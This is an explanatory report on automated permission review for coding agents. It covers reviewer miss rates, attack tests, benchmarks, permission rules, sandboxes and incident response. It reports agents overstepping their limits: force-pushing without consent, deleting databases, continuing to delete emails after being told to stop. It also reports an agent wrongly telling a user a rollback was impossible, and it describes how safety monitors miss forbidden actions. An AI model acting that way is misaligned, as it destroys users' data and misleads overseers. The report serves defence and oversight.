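### The launch figures and the commonest miss

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Those rates are for a reviewer that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Sonnet 5 has since replaced as the usual default.

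| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary work, because the agents were trying to do what users had asked and actually attempted the calls. But 17% of 52 is about nine misses, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to spot too.

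In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user was talking about the same pull request but didn't mention overwriting anything. The model also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

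The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" without the name of the branch doesn't lift the block. An approval normally covers one action. The stricter standard addresses the most common miss, but Anthropic gives no figure for how much it has helped.

Auto mode also enforces restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But the model finds them by rereading the conversation at each check, so a restriction can be lost when the harness condenses a long session, as Summer Yue believes happened with her inbox. Condensing the session doesn't remove a deny rule.

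### Apollo's attacks and the flagged sessions

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

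On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. Anthropic reports only the misses, so it is unclear whether the stricter review also blocked more harmless calls. Anthropic cautions against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

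Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode the share was 2.4%, and auto mode did better at every level of severity.

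These percentages don't measure how often sessions in either mode go wrong, because they leave out every session that wasn't flagged. They also don't establish which mode had more harmful sessions overall. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, even though auto mode had the lower percentage. If the systems flagged both modes at the same rate, auto mode would have a clear advantage.

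The users also chose their own modes. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. They may just as easily have used auto mode for longer tasks, where more can go wrong. The comparison still adds to the tester study because the users were doing real work and had something to lose.

### AmPermBench and other independent tests

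Independent researchers tested auto mode on a harder kind of case and got much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and clean up files or branches. Each request makes the user's aim clear but may not specify exactly which items the agent is allowed to change. A reference answer defines the permitted items.

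In April 2026, 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted items got through, partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits to project files, which skip review. Among the 160 actions that the model did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones, so it was no more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't consider the two results contradictory.

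In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again, with and without an added sentence stating which items the agent could change.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
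|---|---|---|---|
| Missed during the original tasks | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Missed on a second review | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Missed once the limits were stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| False alarms on a second review | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| False alarms once the limits were stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Forbidden changes remained at the end of 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, compared with 54 of Codex's. Part of this difference came from the agents, because Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 forbidden actions while Codex's proposed 84. With so few actions to review, the figures for Claude Code are rough. Its reviewer missed 13 of the 24 the first time, then 10 and 16 in two later reviews of the same actions.

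The added sentence made such a difference because the reviewers had usually lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and only the reference answer specified that the files had to be the user's own. A reviewer had no information about that requirement, but it could still have blocked the deletion because the user hadn't clearly authorized it. Anthropic instructs its model to treat the agent's own choices as not clearly authorized.

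Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce the number of forbidden actions missed in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, switching to Opus 5.5 appeared to cut the misses from ten to one, but only because the model refused to carry out the second pass and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of banking and messaging tasks, the same switch raised the number of legitimate actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

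Withholding tool outputs from the reviewer can also make it miss more forbidden actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. In tests of several models under a common procedure, reviewers who knew the limits missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. When the limits weren't stated, seeing the outputs didn't reduce misses overall. Yang and colleagues didn't include attackers who plant text in the reviewer's material, so their results can't show whether Anthropic would gain or lose by restoring the outputs.

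Codex's reviewer sometimes approved an action even after recognizing that the user hadn't authorized it. When the limits were stated, the reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorization and medium for risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. This partly reflects policy, since OpenAI says the reviewer may approve low-risk actions and needs sufficient authorization only for high-risk ones.

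A reviewing model can also miss harm that a command doesn't reveal. When Wu and colleagues tested Caper, auto mode let an agent run a deployment tool exactly as the user had asked, but the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. The reviewing model wasn't Claude Code's usual one, but a better model might also have allowed the command, since neither the request nor the command showed that the file would be overwritten.

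### What a miss rate means over 500 calls

A miss rate applies only to dangerous calls, so the risk to a user also depends on how often the agent proposes them. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. (Both numbers are invented.) If *p* is that chance and *m* is the miss rate, a call is both dangerous and missed with probability *pm*. The probability that at least one dangerous call runs in *n* calls is then:

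```
1 - (1 - pm)^n
```

| Reviewer | Miss rate | Chance that a dangerous call runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39.4% |
| People in the tester study | 86.4% | 35.1% |
| Auto mode on AmPermBench, November 2026 | 54% | 23.7% |
| Auto mode on real overreach, March 2026 | 17% | 8.1% |
| Auto mode in the tester study | 11% | 5.4% |

If people check as the testers did, permission prompts reduce the risk only from 39.4% to 35.1%. Automated review, at an 11% miss rate, reduces it much more, but the benefit shrinks if it encourages people to give agents more work. The risk under automated review would also reach 35% after about 3,900 calls, nearly eight times as many as in the estimate for permission prompts.

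At the launch false alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also block about two harmless calls in the 500. Over 100 such runs at an 11% miss rate, it would block about 200 harmless calls and 45 dangerous ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. A block is therefore weak evidence that the review is preventing harm. At the same false alarm rate, a session with only 26 reviewed calls would have a 10% chance of a mistaken block. Mistakes alone could explain why, as Vorwerck reports, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Vorwerck describes as evidence that auto mode has a real effect.

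The formula makes the unrealistic assumption that calls are independent, meaning that neither a dangerous call nor a reviewer's miss makes another more likely. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may propose several dangerous commands in a row, and a reviewer that accepts the first because it lacks information will probably accept the rest. If the average number of dangerous calls stays the same, this clustering means that fewer sessions involve harm, but the harm in those sessions is worse.

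The miss rates may not apply to a particular user either. The 11% comes from commands that Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous, while the 54% comes from requests that researchers chose because they were ambiguous. A user whose agent works on a shared computing cluster may face mostly ambiguous requests. The formula also assumes that a reviewer sees every call, but auto mode doesn't review edits to project files. Trying several miss rates would show whether a decision based on the formula changes with the rate.

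### Where Anthropic still advises a person to check

Automated review most clearly helps people who would otherwise use bypass mode, since even a reviewer that misses half of the dangerous calls stops the other half. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that this happened most often when full access was on and both the sandbox and automated review were off. Either protection might have prevented the deletions, so the reports don't show how much automated review alone would have helped.

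Given the gap between 89% and 13.6%, automated review is also a good replacement for prompts that people answer dozens of times a day while doing something else.

The comparison with careful review is much less certain. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, after the better results, Anthropic made auto mode the default but repeated its advice to review changes to such infrastructure personally. Even attentive people missed 24.2% of harmful requests with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, although those requests differed from the ones in Anthropic's tests.

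A person's main advantage is knowing things that the request leaves out. A user who asks for old files to be deleted usually knows whose files they are and whether colleagues still need them. Most AmPermBench tasks left out this kind of information. The user could also state the limits at the start. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits included in the request, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the researchers took those limits from the reference answers, and a real user may not think of every limit in advance. An approval prompt just before the agent changes a live system gives the user another chance to notice a missing limit.

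Some auto mode users already work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses it for most tasks but turns it off for work on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Kunsman decides by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. The work checked by hand includes using Terraform, the program that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database.

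## Choosing which calls may run unasked and limiting the damage

Kunsman turns off automated review for live infrastructure because a mistake there would cost too much. Anyone who sets up an agent can sort calls by cost in the same way and give each kind of call one of three rules. "Allow" lets the call run without a prompt, "ask" sends it to a person or a reviewing model, and "never" blocks it. Four questions help to choose the rule:

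- Can the user undo the call?
- Does it reach beyond the workspace, meaning the folder or test environment set aside for the agent?
- Does it touch secrets or money?
- Did the user ask for it?

If the user can undo a call, and it stays in the workspace and involves neither secrets nor money, the rule can be "allow". For any other call, the rule depends on whether the user would ever ask this agent to make it. If not, "never" blocks nothing they want and doesn't depend on anyone's attention, though most people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" even for private information that their tasks didn't require. The remaining calls get "ask", and whoever answers the prompt decides whether the user requested this particular call, with this recipient or amount.

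An agent that runs overnight has nobody to answer its prompts, so any call marked "ask" has to be refused. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, warns developers not to treat an operator's absence as permission. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a mode that refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user.

Here is how the questions apply to some ordinary calls:

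| Call | Can the user undo it? | Beyond the workspace? | Secrets or money? | Would the user ask for it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Nothing to undo | No | Not if secrets are kept elsewhere | Yes | Allow |
| Edit a project file | Yes, with version control | No | No | Yes | Allow |
| Run the project's tests | Usually | Not in a sandbox | No | Yes | Allow in a sandbox |
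| Install a package the project already lists | Usually | Yes, it brings in outside code | No | Yes | Allow in a sandbox |
| Open a web page | No | Yes | Only if the address contains private data | Often | Allow for listed sites, otherwise ask |
| Push code to a shared server | With some effort | Yes | Only if the code contains secrets | Often | Ask |
| Read a file of access tokens | No | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Ask, or never if the task needs no login |
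| Delete files outside the project | Only from a backup | Yes | Possibly | Sometimes | Ask |
| Email a customer | No | Yes | Possibly | Sometimes | Ask |
| Send a payment | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Ask |
| Delete backups or logs | No | Yes | Possibly | Almost never | Never |

Some of these rules are debatable, and Anthropic's reviewing model is more lenient about two of the calls. By default, it lets the agent push to most branches of the project's own repository, and read the project's credentials file to send each credential to the service it belongs to. That may suit a developer who works alone, but a team whose server publishes every push to customers has a good reason to add an "ask" rule for pushes, which Claude Code enforces even under automated review.

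UT Austin's slides use five tiers instead of three rules. An agent can open a draft pull request without approval as long as it notifies someone, which is a sensible compromise for calls that colleagues can see but the user can reverse. For emails, grades and deployments, a person must approve the exact effect. Deleting data or replacing a master key requires two people or an emergency procedure, which is stricter than the table above and probably impractical for someone working alone.

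### Why allowing a programming language allows nearly everything

Suppose a user sets "ask" for deleting files and for using the network, and "allow" for any command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files, open network connections, read whatever the user can read and start other programs, including the ones the user wanted to be asked about. Because the start of the command matches the "allow" rule, the harness runs it without asking, even if the program does something the "ask" rules were meant to catch. Nearly half of Claude Code's terminal users seem to have a rule at least this broad.

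Some rules that don't mention a programming language are just as broad. Claude Code suspends several of these during automated review, including rules for starting subagents and for running a project's own scripts through a package manager. It keeps narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. But that rule specifies only the command, and an agent that can edit the project can change what the tests do.

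Rules that block specific commands are hard to make complete. Zhong and colleagues point out that a user who wants to prevent deletion would have to block the usual delete command, several others with the same effect, and the equivalent in every programming language. Claude Code's built-in protection for the home directory covers two delete commands, but Anthropic notes that other approved commands can still delete the directory.

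Narrower rules aren't always practical either. A rule that allowed only the long script Codex wrote to replace one word would never match again, while the rule that Codex suggested would let the editing program change any file. For an agent that writes its own commands, allowing Python inside a sandbox is usually better than trying to list safe Python commands.

### Limits that work when nobody reviews

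The limits below work even if nobody looks at a call, because the operating system or an outside service enforces them.

| Limit | What it contains | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account with few rights | Damage to anything the account can't reach | Everything the agent needs for its work |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a forgotten or stolen token after it expires | Anything done before then |
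| Sandbox with restricted files | Damage to the user's other files | The project, and any secrets shared with the sandbox |
| Sandbox with restricted network | Leaks to sites that aren't on the list | Leaks through permitted sites |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, messages, payments and work since the last backup |
| Spending limit | The total cost | Wrong payments below the limit, and harm that costs nothing |

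*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, shows why an agent needs its own account with few permissions. In its example, a company gives an agent that installs software updates permission to write anywhere on its computers. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An account that could install updates but not change logs would have prevented the deletion. The agencies also warn that permissions tend to be too broad from the start, as when an email assistant can write to every inbox in the company.

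The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that Crane had created for another purpose and left in a file, so an expiry date might have saved the data. Expiry gives little protection if the agent misuses a token issued for its current task. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a token valid for only one minute would have allowed it.

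Willison thinks running agents in a container, a common kind of sandbox, is a reasonable risk for most people, even though programs occasionally escape. He prefers to run them on somebody else's computer, through a service such as GitHub Codespaces that provides a temporary machine in the cloud. The worst outcomes he expects there are that an attacker steals the code he copied to the machine, or that bad code reaches the attached repository. He thinks most people use neither option and hope to catch mistakes in time.

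In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes also blocked test suites and builds. The harness offered to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. In Claude Code, an allow rule can approve such a rerun without a prompt unless the user chooses a strict setting that prevents reruns. Even inside the sandbox, a command can delete the whole project folder. A sandbox for shell commands also doesn't restrict a mail tool that runs on another company's server.

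Backups have to be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete them. Grigorev lost his database and its automatic backups to the same command. Git is a weaker backup than it seems because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which the agent can delete or overwrite. Zhong and colleagues add that Git doesn't save files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive.

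Willison combined several of these limits when he had Claude Code test how quickly applications started on Fly.io, a hosting company. He created a separate organization, gave it a $5 budget and issued a key that could change only that organization's applications. An agent that makes payments should have a limit on the total as well as on each payment, because small payments can add up to a large loss.

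None of these limits protects data that the agent is allowed to read if it can also send data. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails and looks up their orders could send one customer's home address to another using only permitted calls, even if it has its own account, a token that expires within the hour and a network connection only to the order database and the mail server. The company could reduce the risk by giving the agent only the orders of the customer who wrote, or by having a person approve replies that contain personal details.

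### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Another way to limit damage is to let the agent make changes freely but delay their effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stores an agent's changes separately from the user's real files. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself.

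YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent would normally lack this information, because a command that deletes a file may print nothing about it. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to tidy code layout also deleted documentation. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, no hint to look for damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. Without it, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other one.

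In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. Another replaced the project's settings with defaults meant for a live system. YoloFS was still holding these changes, so a user could have rejected them. However, the researchers used a program in place of a user and didn't test whether people would. Someone who approves prompts by habit may well approve the final list of changes too, especially if the agent has said the changes were expected.

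A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. YoloFS cut the average number of times Claude Code needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so a sandbox can reduce prompts just as much. These counts exclude the user's final review, which also takes time.

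YoloFS can undo a deletion because it controls the old version of a file and when the new one replaces it. Nobody has that control over a sent email, because the recipient's copy is on a computer the sender can't reach. A harness could save the email as a draft, but a person would then have to approve it, just as they would with a permission prompt.

Canceling a leaked key doesn't undo what the recipient has already done with it. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent reads files in places such as the user's home directory, and the user can allow or block a file or folder from then on. These rules apply to the file itself, so they work whichever command or programming language the agent uses. They don't control the network, so an agent can still send out the contents of any file it has permission to read.

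### When official guidance requires a person's approval

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents on 9 December 2025. It introduced the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks. The six national agencies released their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that took part. These two documents and two others on the same subject single out different actions.

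| Guidance | When a person should approve |
|---|---|
| OWASP's list, as security companies summarize it | Changes to the agent's goal or plan, high-impact actions, anything destructive |
| The six agencies | Actions where an error is costly, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and deletion of critical records; any deletion of logs |
| Microsoft | Access to financial data, sharing outside the company, account changes |
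| Framework available from LatticeFlow | Financial transactions, data deletion, outside communications, changes to system settings |

The summaries of OWASP's list come from Fidelis Security and Aikido. Requiring approval when an agent's goal changes is the hardest of these requirements to put into practice, because a harness can't easily detect that the agent has begun to pursue something else. The table's other entries describe calls, and a harness can intercept a call such as a payment. The framework from LatticeFlow, a company that tests AI systems, is the easiest to turn into rules because it names ordinary kinds of action. It also requires giving the approver enough context to decide.

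Read literally, the agencies' entry for network traffic would cover every web page, so an "ask" rule for unfamiliar destinations seems a more workable reading. The agencies advise companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which leaves each company to decide what counts as serious. They are firmer that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary, so telling the model to ask "when appropriate" would not meet this requirement.

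The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve calls with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. People would then have fewer calls to approve, but agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company that followed it would not let an agent send payments or work on a live customer database, even with approval. OWASP accepts that agents will do consequential work and focuses on controlling it. Its *General controls* recommends that organizations list the actions an agent may never take on its own and enforce the list in software, much like the "never" rules above.

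*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also lists the risk that an agent's persuasive explanation may lead a person to approve a harmful action. A company can therefore follow every entry in the table and still have little protection if its staff rely on the agent's description of each call.

### Signs of a harmful call and the first steps

Users don't always notice damage when it happens. In 10% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the user found out only later, sometimes because deleting faulty code had also made its error messages disappear. These signs should prompt a closer look:

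- files, records or settings have changed that had nothing to do with the task
- the user finds messages, posts or payments they don't recognize
- the agent contacts a new destination, or sends a familiar tool more data than usual
- new tokens or permissions appear, or the agent tries to delete logs
- the agent's report doesn't match the files, the mailbox or the bank's records

To use the alerts that Microsoft recommends, a company first has to record how the agent normally behaves. The agencies suggest also reducing an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, which can limit the harm before anyone has read the alert.

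The user should then stop the agent by ending its process, not by sending it a message. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. Subagents, scheduled runs and other sessions may also be active and need to be stopped separately. If the agent runs on a machine the user can't reach, canceling its credentials may be the fastest way to stop it.

Even after the agent has stopped, the user should revoke every credential it could read, including those it doesn't appear to have used, because an attacker may have a copy. The user has to revoke each credential at the service that issued it, since deleting a token from a file leaves the token valid. The service's records may show whether anyone used the credential before it was revoked.

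Next, before repairing anything, the user should copy the conversation, the harness's logs and the outside services' logs to a place the agent can't write to, because restoring a system can overwrite the evidence. The agencies recommend keeping agents away from logs from the start. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records. UT Austin's slides stress this with the example of Replit's agent, which wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

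Once the logs are safe, the user can restore the data from a copy made before the harm began, preferably to a separate location so they can check the data first. If no copy seems to exist, they should ask the hosting company before rebuilding anything, since AWS and Railway have both recovered databases that their customers thought were gone. A leak can't be undone in this way, so the user has to work out from the logs which data got out and tell the people it concerns.

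Before the agent runs again, the user should change whatever let the call through, such as a broad allow rule or a token with too many rights. The agencies advise organizations to write and test these procedures before an incident. A small team can test them by restoring a backup once and checking that everyone knows how to cancel the agent's credentials.
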